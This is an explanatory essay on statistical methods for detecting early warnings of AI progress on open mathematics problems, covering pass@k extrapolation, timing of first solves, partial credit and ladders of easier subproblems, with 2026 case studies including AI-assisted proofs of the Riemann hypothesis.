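Average costs are misleading if they leave out the failures. Adamczewski reports that solved conjectures cost an average of $6 for GPT-5.5 and $10 for Claude Opus 4.8, so GPT-5.5 looks cheaper. But GPT-5.5 solved fewer conjectures, 26% against 30%, and those it missed may have been the more expensive ones. If every failed attempt used its full $50 budget, the total cost per solve was nearly $150 for GPT-5.5 and about $127 for Opus 4.8, which makes Opus 4.8 the cheaper model.

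Without any solves, the evaluator cannot track cost per solve and knows only that the money spent so far was not enough.

### Estimating success rates that are too small to see

A model that fails to solve a problem in ten attempts may have a success rate of 5%, 0.01% or zero, and these rates would have very different implications for an early warning. If the rate is small but rising, the evaluator might anticipate the ability long before the first solve.

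Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced PassUntil, which runs a model until it has succeeded r times, usually once or twice, and estimates its success rate as r divided by the number of attempts. They tested a series of small language models on tasks where ordinary tests gave scores of zero, and found success rates of around one in 100,000 that rose steadily with model size. Before training the largest model, they used the smaller ones to predict its score on a programming test almost exactly. An evaluator would want this kind of advance notice from open problems.

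The method depends on cheap attempts. Hu and colleagues capped the number at about 100,000 per task. At $300 per attempt, that many would cost $30 million for one open problem. If the model reaches the cap without succeeding, the evaluator has only an upper limit on its success rate.

Even many failures don't rule out a useful success rate. Epoch AI picked ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs and ran it another 100 times on each, and it solved none of them. By the rule of three, its success rate on any one of them could still be about 2%. In an example from Epoch AI, a model that gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

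Zero solves in earlier runs can also lead to false alarms, because a later solve may look like a new ability. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions then solved seven of the 83, but in only ten of 664 runs. The paper cautions that "never" is "a statement about our runs" and concludes that the original agent would probably have done the same with more runs.

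#### Extending the curve

If it is too expensive to make thousands of attempts, an evaluator can make a few and extrapolate. Brown and colleagues gave several models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that pass@k often followed a simple curve:

pass@k ≈ exp(akᵇ)

The constants a and b, both negative here, depend on the model and the problem set. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of them even with 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to extrapolate.

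*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the curve comes from. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over many problems shrinks much more slowly if enough of them have success rates close to zero, because those problems stay unsolved long after the easy ones are solved. The future shape of the curve therefore depends mostly on the problems the evaluator knows least about. In 100 attempts at a problem with a success rate well below 1%, the evaluator will usually see no successes.

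Researchers deal with this by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, and recommend using most of the attempts on the hardest problems. They made more accurate forecasts than earlier methods did, but they assume that every problem has a success rate above zero and that the model doesn't learn from one attempt to the next. The first assumption may be false for open problems, since a model may lack an idea that the proof requires.

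Adding problems does not remove the need for such assumptions. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many problems there are. For example, after 16 attempts, a problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 looks almost exactly like an impossible one, because the model has a 98% chance of failing every attempt. Yet given 1,000 attempts, the model will probably solve that problem at least once, which it could never do with an impossible one.

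The resulting uncertainty can be very large. For one model on a set of competition mathematics problems, Singh and Singh calculated that the results of 16 attempts per problem were compatible with anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% of the problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The figure based on 10,000 attempts per problem was 3.1%. Astra made far fewer than 16 attempts at most of the 56 problems it tried repeatedly without success.

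#### Extrapolating from the most promising cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model that refuses to give dangerous instructions in a small test would give them once millions of people were using it. Their forecasts use only the cases where success is most likely. For each query, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the worst case among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

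The method assumes that later queries resemble those in the test and that the ten highest scores already follow the line. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could also measure very small probabilities without waiting for a harmful answer, because they chose a specific answer in advance and calculated how likely the model was to produce it. Researchers can't do this for an open problem because they don't yet know the proof.

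The evaluator would have to estimate each probability from actual solves, and a problem with no solves gets a score of minus infinity, which cannot go on the line. In FrontierMath Erdős, Astra solved five problems at least once, half the number the method uses. Even with enough solves, the forecast would be about the easiest problem in a larger collection, not about when a model will solve a particular problem that has resisted every attempt.

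#### Splitting a rare success into steps

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by dividing a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets halfway to a proof and one in 100 of those goes on to finish, for an overall success rate of one in 10,000. An evaluator who could restart the model from the halfway point could estimate each rate with several hundred attempts, instead of tens of thousands of complete ones. But this requires a way to score unfinished proofs, which a checker that only accepts or rejects finished proofs does not provide.

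## When the first solve comes

An evaluator who cannot measure a very small success rate can still record the date a model first solves a problem. Luck alone can move that date by a year. The recorded date also depends on when somebody gave the model the problem and when they announced the result.

### How long conjectures lasted before AI

Researchers were timing solves long before AI produced any. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's study for the research group AI Impacts, recorded when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and resolved. Many were still open, so Bergal didn't know how long they would last. She used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each age, it calculates the share of conjectures resolved at that age, out of those that had stayed open that long. A conjecture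 that is still open is included in these calculations only up to its current age.

The resulting curve closely fits a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures open today would still be open in 117 years, however old they already are. This is equivalent to saying that the hazard, the rate at which open conjectures are solved, is constant. If the hazard is h per year, the share still open after t years is e^(−ht), and the half-life is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69/h. Bergal's half-life corresponds to a hazard of about 0.6% a year.

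*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) estimated that an open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year, for an average wait of 100 years. The estimate used dates for 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of which had been solved. But three other waiting-time distributions fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette concluded that the data were too poor for a meaningful answer. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, so any list contains many young conjectures that mathematicians have had little time to solve. Conjectures that are solved within a few years rarely become famous enough to be listed. Bergal warns of similar biases, such as people remembering an old conjecture more readily if someone solved it.

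Hisano and Sornette's best guess was nevertheless a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. (This is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) If the chance of a solution is a constant 1% a year, 41% is the chance of a solution within the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024. But by 2012 the first 41 years had already passed without a solution, so the chance for the remaining 12 was only about 11%.

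These studies give a rough idea of how fast mathematicians solve open problems. At Bergal's rate, they would solve about one problem from a pool of 50 every three and a half years, or about 0.07 a quarter.

### A first solve when the rate keeps doubling

Suppose AI systems start at that pace on 50 problems, and the rate then doubles every quarter. With t measured in quarters, the hazard for the first solve is:

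h(t) = 0.07 × 2ᵗ

The chance of still having no solve at time t depends on the total hazard up to then, H(t), which is the area under this curve:

H(t) = 0.07 × (2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2

chance of no solve by time t = e^(−H(t))

The chance of a solve reaches 5% when e^(−H) = 0.95, which gives H = 0.051, 2ᵗ = 1.51 and t = 0.6 quarters. It reaches 95% when H = 3.0, which gives 2ᵗ = 30.7 and t = 4.9 quarters. The first solve therefore has a 90% chance of falling between about two months and 15 months after the start. Over that period the underlying rate rises twentyfold, from 0.11 to 2.1 solves a quarter.

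A whole year would pass without a solve 22% of the time, although the rate would have risen sixteenfold by the end of it.

The date of the first solve is also weak evidence that the rate is rising. A constant rate of 0.23 solves a quarter would give the same even chance of a solve in the first three quarters. A first solve exactly at the end of that period is only about 2.4 times as likely if the rate is doubling as if it is constant.

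A pool of 500 equally difficult problems would start at 0.7 solves a quarter. The table gives the timing in quarters for each pool.

| Event | 5% chance by | Even chance by | 95% chance by | Rise in the rate from first to last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solve, 50 problems | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 20-fold |
| First solve, 500 problems | 0.07 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.8-fold |
| Tenth solve, 500 problems | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.6-fold |

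The larger pool produces its first solve sooner, but its narrower range is partly an effect of the starting date. If evaluators had been attempting both pools since the solve rate was close to zero, the 90% range for the first solve would be 5.9 quarters wide for each. The larger pool's range would fall 3.3 quarters earlier, because a tenfold increase in pool size has the same effect as 3.3 quarterly doublings of the solve rate.

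A more lasting benefit of the large pool is that it keeps producing solves. Its tenth solve comes at roughly the same time as the small pool's first, and the date of that tenth solve is much less random. The large pool would average 1, 2, 4 and 8 solves in its first four quarters, which an observer could recognize as growth. The small pool would average 1.5 solves in the entire year.

Suppose a dangerous ability arrives when the solve rate in the small pool reaches one per quarter, which happens after 3.8 quarters. There is a 26% chance that the small pool will have had no solves by then, in which case an evaluator waiting for the first solve would get no warning. With a pool of 500 problems, that chance is practically zero.

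All of this assumes that solves arrive independently, that their rate rises smoothly, and that people are always trying every problem with the latest models. But new models appear a few times a year, success on tasks with many steps can rise abruptly, and one new technique may solve several problems in a week. Solves would then come in clusters, which would make their dates even harder to interpret.

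### Ability, attempt and announcement

The example also assumes that everyone hears about a solve immediately. In practice, a model may be able to solve a problem long before anyone asks it to, and the developer may keep a solution private for a while. Outside observers know only the announcement date, and each delay before it shortens the lead time.

The first official AI solve on FrontierMath: Open Problems, in March 2026, came from a model that had already failed the test. The problem belongs to Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure can get before it must contain a certain pattern. It concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points together with groups of them. Given a number n, the aim is to use as many points as possible, each in at least one group, so that for any choice of groups, at most n points belong to exactly one chosen group. The best known construction reached 43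 points for n = 15. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, a solution had to be a program that beat this construction by a constant factor, starting no later than n = 15.

Epoch AI reported that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published the conjecture in 2019 and had since tried several times to prove it, without success. Brian had wondered whether the approach the AI eventually took might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out.

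GPT-5.4 Pro was a strong model when OpenAI released it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model scored 50% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath's problems with known answers and 38% on the fourth and hardest tier. But according to the blog Garry's List, it solved none of the open problems in its first evaluation. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price later got the hypergraph solution from the same model.

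Epoch AI finished its general testing software only after that solve. It then gave the problem to several other models, four times each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. Epoch AI also included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 to look for the earliest model that could solve it, but they failed every time.

Four failed runs are too few to establish when models gained an ability. A model that solves the problem a quarter of the time, as Opus 4.6 did, would fail four times in a row 32% of the time. The combined results are somewhat stronger evidence. The three successful models solved the problem in 5 of 12 runs and the others in none of 12, which gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the successful models were probably better at this problem as a group. But the date when a model first became able to solve it is still unknown and may remain so.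 Epoch AI also wanted to test Gemini 3 Pro, but it was no longer available.

Which solve counts as the first depends on which problems Epoch AI keeps on its list. On March 5, it removed another problem, whose page describes an AI-generated solution, because no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. The hypergraph problem came off the list in July, so neither solve counts on the current list.

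Something similar happened with the existence of nonsofic groups (algebraic structures that shuffles of finite sets cannot approximate), one of the ten results OpenAI announced in August. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two public models, Sol and Fable, later proved this result in their ordinary chat interfaces. The people prompting them had the advantage of knowing that a proof existed. Still, an observer who dated the ability from OpenAI's announcement would have credited the unreleased model with something that public models could also do.

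#### A forecast for May 2026

Forecasts are also hard to test when there are so few solves. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 118 forecasters answered *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, predicting how many AI solves the list would show on May 1, 2026. They gave about a 63% chance to one or fewer, 29% to exactly two, and 8% to more than two. If they were counting the March solve, these are almost exactly the probabilities you would get by assuming that further solves arrive at random, with an average of 0.47 by the deadline.

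The correct answer was one or fewer. Someone who had expected twice as many further solves would still have given that answer a 39% chance, so it was only 1.6 times as likely under the lower expectation. It was also no guide to the following weeks, since OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture on May 20.

### From two solves to seventeen

FrontierMath Erdős launched on September 1 with two solves from the scored run and three from Epoch AI's extra attempts. By October 29, the web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's list showed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, including solutions by anyone and by any means. Many of the 12 new solutions came from a single OpenAI release in October.

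This was much faster than the human pace. At a hazard of 0.6% to 1% per problem per year, mathematicians would be expected to solve 0.1 to 0.2 of these 68 problems in three months. Even if that rate had doubled every quarter since January, the expected number of solves from August to October would have been about one. The pace did not slow afterwards. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

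The two solves came from one model's single $300 attempts, while the 17 could come from any number of people and AI systems, with any budget and any number of attempts. The increase over two months therefore does not mean that AI became eight and a half times better at these problems. A fair comparison would give a newer model the same single attempts under the same $300 limit.

On September 1, an observer could have concluded from the first two solves that AI could solve some of these problems, but would have had almost no basis for predicting the next fifteen. Suppose the observer had assumed a true solve rate of 10%, the top of the 95% confidence interval, and one more attempt at each of the 66 remaining problems. They would have forecast six or seven more solves, with about a 1 in 500 chance of fifteen or more.

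Astra's extra attempts provided slightly more information. Ecologists use Chao's estimator to work out roughly how many species a survey has missed. They square the number of species seen exactly once and divide by twice the number seen exactly twice. Astra solved two problems exactly once and one exactly twice, so the estimate is 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 more problems that it could solve. This is meant as a minimum, and it is crude here because Epoch AI did not try every problem equally often. It also applies only to Astra under similar conditions, but the observer needed to know whether anyone had a stronger system and was about to use it on these problems.

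OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Leech and colleagues. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The results all became public on October 6 or soon after, although one major paper, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has September 30 in its file name. A chart of solves by publication date would therefore show a sudden jump in October even if the model's ability had grown steadily for months. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that nobody knows when AI models first became capable of the results announced earlier, either.

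The new solves also make the list less useful for testing later models, whose training data may include the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing any problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. For a model trained on data up to November, at most 51 problems would remain. Astra solved none of those, so its score would fall from two out of 68 to zero out of 51, level with the models it had beaten. If the new model also solved none, its true solve rate on them could still be as high as 5.7%.

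## Credit for partial progress

A count of solves gives zero both to an attempt that achieved nothing and to one that fell a single step short. Partial credit is a score for what an unsuccessful attempt on the full problem produced, such as a better bound on some quantity, a proof of a special case, a conditional result (a proof that relies on an unproved assumption) or a flawed proof that referees judge repairable.

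Such results are much more common than solves, so a small test can measure their rate. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians' trial of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions by repeatedly rewriting programs. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. The 95% confidence interval for how often it makes such an improvement is about 24% to 46%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two models, detecting a doubling of that rate would take only about 30 problems per model, compared with about 750 for a doubling from 3% to 6%.

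However, small gains may have little to do with solving hard problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, noted that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the AlphaEvolve results in a few months.

### When partial credit can serve as a warning

Partial credit is a useful warning if better systems earn more of it, high partial scores tend to come before full solves, and solving a trivial variant of the problem earns none.

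Trivial variants are a nuisance for anyone who collects AI attempts at open problems. On the website *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, reviewers can label an answer "partial" if it makes some nontrivial progress, "trivial" if it follows immediately from known results, or "technicality" if it fits the wording of the problem but misses its intention.

Conditional results are especially easy to overstate. *AI and Number Theory* (Shi, 2026), a problem list from a May 2026 workshop, mentions that the Riemann hypothesis is true if a particular infinite sum never goes below zero on a certain interval. Mathematicians already knew this, so a system that proved the hypothesis by assuming the sum never goes below zero there would have contributed nothing.

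One safeguard is to decide in advance what will count as partial progress. Shi's list does this for five of its 21 "big problems". For example, Waring's problem is to find how many k-th powers are needed to add up to any large whole number. On Shi's list, the full goal is a proof that 4k are always enough, and any limit proportional to k counts as progress.

It is harder to know whether a partial result predicts a solve. The M23 polynomial that mathematicians found with AI help in August settles one case of the inverse Galois problem, which asks whether every finite group is the symmetry group of some polynomial. Shi's list had suggested in May that AI might help with specific groups such as M23, but not with the general problem. The suggestion about M23 was good, but the result covers only one group out of infinitely many, so it gives little reason to expect a general proof soon. To test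 a scoring rule properly, an evaluator would have to follow many problems and check whether those with partial progress were solved sooner than those without.

Even a rule that passes this test can fail if systems become strong enough to skip the intermediate results and go straight to a full proof.

### Partial results on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the best case so far for partial credit, because AI systems produced two major partial results in the months before the full proof.

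The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a point in the plane and returns another. The points it sends to zero are called its zeros. Apart from some that mathematicians understand well, they all lie in a vertical strip where the horizontal coordinate (the "real part") is between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros in this strip lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Their positions determine how much the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. If no zero has a real part above 7/8, the error is at most roughly x^(7/8), and if they are all on the centre line, it is at most roughly x^(1/2). There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. The first limit allows an error of about 10³⁵ in that count, and the second about 10²⁰.

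This suggests two ways to score progress. One is the share of zeros that mathematicians have proved to be on the line, and the other is the share of the strip where they have ruled out zeros. In May, Shi's list set a target for each, asking for a proof that either 100% of zeros are on the line or none are to the right of 0.99999. Reaching the first target would not prove the hypothesis, because "100%" here allows exceptions as long as they become vanishingly rare.

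| Date in 2026 | Zeros proved to be on the line | Strip ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| May | at least 41.6% | only a narrowing sliver |
| August 10 | at least 67.2% | only a narrowing sliver |
| October 6 | at least 67.2% | 25% |
| November 20 | all | everything except the line |

The August result came from an attempt on the full problem. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude did not prove it, but raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The result also earned no credit under the targets in Shi's list.

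That verdict was about the problem, but an evaluator is more interested in the system. Claude had beaten a long-standing record in a subject experts had worked on for decades, which was evidence of unusual ability whether or not the method led to further progress. Another Claude model helped finish the full proof 102 days later.

OpenAI's October result was much harder to dismiss. Its 199-page proof, which Lean also checked, showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so this also ruled out real parts below 1/8, excluding a quarter of the strip in total. The excluded region on the right was 12,500 times as wide as Shi's list required. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already followed from this weaker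 version. The result would therefore have scored close to the maximum on usefulness but 25% on distance.

Levent Alpöge released the full proof 45 days later, in 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Claude. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports an independent check with the same result. Five days after the announcement, a team at Anthropic replaced the proof with one of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

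#### What the full proof owed to OpenAI's release

Alpöge dates the earliest idea in his proof to October 6, the day of OpenAI's release. He traces it to a lesser argument in OpenAI's work rather than to the 7/8 theorem itself. That argument dealt with Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that number theorists had long wanted to rule out. Alpöge recognized the argument as a weak form of a method that Stepanov had used decades earlier on an easier analogue of the Riemann hypothesis.

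Stepanov's method bounds the number of points by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so there can be at most d points. If the polynomial is zero m times over at each point, as x² is zero twice over at x = 0, each point uses up m of the d zeros, so there can be at most d/m points. This repetition is called multiplicity, and it makes the method powerful. OpenAI's argument did not use multiplicity, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute and then a way to repeat it many times.

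If this account is right, the full proof drew on the October release, but scoring by bounds would have given no credit for the important part, the separate argument. That argument improved no bound, because the 7/8 theorem already excluded Siegel zeros.

Rubinstein's 265-page guide is an early account of a proof that few people understand yet, and it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Without the Lean proof, the guide would give only a conditional result, and readers could infer little from the number of hypotheses about how much work remained.

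#### How much warning people got

The useful lead time was at most the 45 days between the 7/8 theorem and the full proof. Alpöge seems to have had the proof by November 15, which leaves 40 days. A company that needs several months to tighten its security would have started too late.

Few people treated the theorem as a warning anyway. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that no one had imagined anybody proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the full hypothesis. That could have meant that the full proof was close, or that experts had been wrong about how the two were connected.

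Forecasts stayed cautious. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar Millennium problems by the end of the year. Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it around 2035. Someone who gave even odds of a proof by 2035, with the same chance every week, would have given that week a chance of less than 0.2%. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls the announcement a huge surprise despite everything AI had already solved that year.

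These forecasters may have been too cautious, but they had no record of similar cases to learn from. One case in which a solve followed a partial result does not show how often that happens.

### Conjectures that turn out to be false

Partial credit works less well when the conjecture is false, because progress towards a proof then leads away from the answer.

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős got slightly more than n pairs by arranging the points in a grid. In 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning the maximum would grow more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. By the 1980s, mathematicians had proved an upper limit proportional to n^(4/3). An evaluator scoring progress towards a proof would have given credit for lowering the exponent from 4/3 towards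 1, but OpenAI's counterexample in May showed that it cannot be lowered all the way to 1.

An evaluator could avoid guessing whether a conjecture will be proved or disproved by scoring the gap between the upper limit and the best known construction. Better proofs and better constructions would both narrow this gap. Here the score would not have given any warning, because the best construction was still essentially Erdős's grid when the counterexample appeared.

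The counterexample was itself a kind of warning about related conjectures. By August 1, OpenAI could list five papers that built on it. One showed that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. (That conjecture held, roughly, that no large set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products.)

For the Jacobian conjecture, partial credit would have been even more misleading. In 1980 Stuart Wang proved it for all maps whose formulas have degree at most two, and a few years later Tzuong-Tsieng Moh proved it for maps of the plane up to degree 100. Those theorems are still true, and they narrowed the search for a counterexample. But until Alpöge posted his three formulas in July, a chart of special cases would have shown steady progress towards a proof, even though the conjecture is false.

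There is also no obvious way to score a search for such a counterexample. An evaluator could reward maps that send two points to the same place and have an almost constant determinant. But it may be impossible to change the last few terms without sending the two points to different places again, so a high score would not mean that a counterexample was near.

False conjectures are common enough for this to matter. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. An evaluator usually cannot tell in advance which conjectures are false.

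### Partial solutions in OpenAI's October release

The same release shows how much the definition of success can change a count. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and said it had solved special cases of another 27%, which is about 234 full solutions and 100 partial ones. Giving the special cases full credit would raise the total by more than 40%, and giving them half credit would raise it by about 21%. There is no general rule for choosing between the two, since a special case can be nearly the whole problem or a small part of it.

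These shares describe the results OpenAI chose to publish. They do not show how often an attempt at a full proof ends in a special case, or whether the special cases are a sign that full solutions will follow.

The release also included flawed proofs, of which OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14 by October 10, four days after publication. A strict grader would have failed the first versions of all 17, although most needed only a correction. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. Giving credit for repairable proofs would have anticipated most of these solves, but only by a few days.

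### Referees and negative marks

Human referees must award credit for repairable proofs because Lean cannot. After an earlier test in February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

The test came from First Proof (2026), a non-profit project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions the organizers already know. Its third test, in October, had ten problems with solutions of at most 12 pages. Five AI systems had 24 hours each and no human help. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the anonymized answers for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. Grading took up to 60 days of expert time for at most 50 solutions, which is a lot for an early-warning task that someone has to run every few months.

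The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems for $1,888. It is software that academics built around GPT-6 Astra, and it calls the model many times. Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Each solved two more problems than in the previous test, at a lower cost. The counts are still so small that even if ProofCouncil solved everything Astra did and two more, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.5.

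Referees were most useful for the system that solved nothing. It used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. A Lean-based test would have recorded only ten failures, but the referees could compare the quality of its work with that of earlier models. They generally found the system less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Evaluators want partial credit to provide this kind of information so that they can place a system with no solves on a scale.

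The referees also graded citations and clarity. They found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average marks for clarity. A system could improve on both without getting better at finding proofs, so an evaluator who wants a warning about mathematical ability should keep these marks separate from the count of correct proofs.

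For the first time, First Proof gave negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no correct solution. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a blank earns zero and a wrong answer loses w points. If a system assigns its answer a probability p of being correct, its expected score from submitting is p − (1 − p)w. It should therefore submit only if p is above w/(1 + w), which is 50% when w is 1 and 75% when w is 3.

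Negative marks discourage bluffing and save referees from reading hopeless proofs, but they mix the ability to find proofs with the ability to recognize errors. A system that submits ten answers, five of them correct, scores zero if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one. If a later version finds the same five proofs but recognizes its errors and leaves the other five blank, it scores five. That is an improvement, and it may matter for safety, but the system can't prove anything new. Negative marks can also deter a system from submitting a promising but incomplete argument, which is the kind of work partial credit is meant to capture. An evaluator could ask for such work separately and let systems mark it as unfinished.

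### Milestones and expert guidance

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have tried to use partial progress more ambitiously, to estimate an AI agent's success rate on a task it almost never completes. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for doing this.

The milestone method multiplies the success rates of separate stages, as in the earlier example of restarting a model halfway through a proof. The evaluator starts the agent at each stage with the previous stages already completed correctly.

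In the expert best-of-N method, the agent proposes N options at a time and a human expert picks the most promising one. The evaluator then lowers the estimated success rate to allow for the expert's help.

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). Both gave less variable estimates than counting successes, but their estimates were biased. The milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks because its assumptions were too restrictive. For example, if the stages implied a success rate of 1%, but the agent also finished by an unplanned route 3% of the time, the method would miss three quarters of the successes.

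Expert best-of-N was worse and underestimated the success rate on every task. Højmark and colleagues attributed this to how the method corrects for the expert's help. Suppose an expert chooses among four options ten times, and the correction treats each choice as a 1 in 4 chance. The estimate is then about 1 in a million. But if two of the four options would have worked at each choice, the agent's real chance of picking a working option all ten times was about 1 in 1,000.

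Underestimating capability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the early warning then comes late. The milestone method is also hard to apply to open problems, because nobody can identify the stages of a proof that nobody has found. An evaluator guessing the stages for the Riemann hypothesis in May might sensibly have chosen ever larger exclusion zones, but the proof that arrived in November did not go through those stages.

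An expert who can recognize a good idea can guide a model even on a problem with no known solution. Alpöge's work with Claude was similar in some ways. Häggström credits the proof to "judicious and patient prompting", and Alpöge supplied some of the early ideas himself before Claude overtook him. A guided solve like this can show that a model is close to solving a problem alone. To estimate how close, an evaluator would need to know how many of Claude's suggestions Alpöge rejected, and how many of those would have worked.

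## Ladders of easier subproblems

Partial credit depends on what a failed attempt happens to produce. An evaluator can instead test a system on a ladder, a series of easier problems, fixed before testing, that leads towards an open problem at the top. Each easier problem is a rung. A system either solves a rung or fails, so Lean or a checking program can still grade the result.

### How to build a ladder

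The simplest kind of rung is the same problem with a smaller parameter, such as a smaller matrix. An evaluator can also weaken the statement. For example, one conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős holds that the van der Waerden numbers grow faster than any exponential. The k-th van der Waerden number is the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to N with two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. Erdős also asked whether the gaps between successive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports a proof that they do by AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes and revises Lean proofs. GPT-6 Astra later failed to settle the harder conjecture.

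Other rungs are variants that mathematicians have already solved, or the lemmas (intermediate results) of a proof that someone thinks might work.

Solved variants are the easiest to find. The January 2026 pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems included "warm-up" versions of its problems that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the models understood the instructions and knew the subject. On the open versions, the models often tried numerical optimization where a new concept was probably necessary, or recognized the problem as open and gave up. The warm-ups were too easy to serve as a warning, because the models had already solved most of them and their scores had little room to rise before the first official AI solve in March.

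*Formal Conjectures* also lists solved statements beside open ones, and its fixed set of 100 solved statements is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 22% of them in a single reply. AlphaProof, a system trained to write Lean proofs, proved 43% to 49% depending on how long it searched, and a development version of AlphaProof Nexus proved 66%. In early runs with modest budgets, all three scored zero on the matching set of 100 open problems, so the solved set could rank systems that tied on the open set. But only half of the solved statements are research results, and a model may have already learned the published argument and only have to write it in Lean. A high score shows that a system can write up a proof, a skill it also needs at the top of the ladder, but not that it can discover one.

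#### A ladder for the 668-row Hadamard matrix

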